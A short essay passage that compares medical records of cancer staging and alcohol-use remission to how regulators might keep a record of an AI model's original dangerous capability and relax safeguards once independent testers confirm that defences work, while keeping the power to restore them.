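A cancer patient's stage at diagnosis stays in the record even if treatment removes every trace of the disease. Doctors who stage the cancer again after chemotherapy record the new result separately. For alcohol use disorder, the DSM instead lets clinicians add "in early remission" to the diagnosis once the patient has gone three months without meeting any criterion except craving.

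The harm an AI model could do may shrink even though the model, unlike a patient, does not recover. Once software companies fix the flaws a model can exploit, the loss from leaving it unguarded might fall from 99 to 9, which would raise the threshold for action from 1% to 10%. Regulators could keep the model's original capability level on record and relax the safeguards once independent testers confirmed that the defences worked. They would need the power to restore those safeguards, because the model could become more dangerous again if someone gave it better tools.
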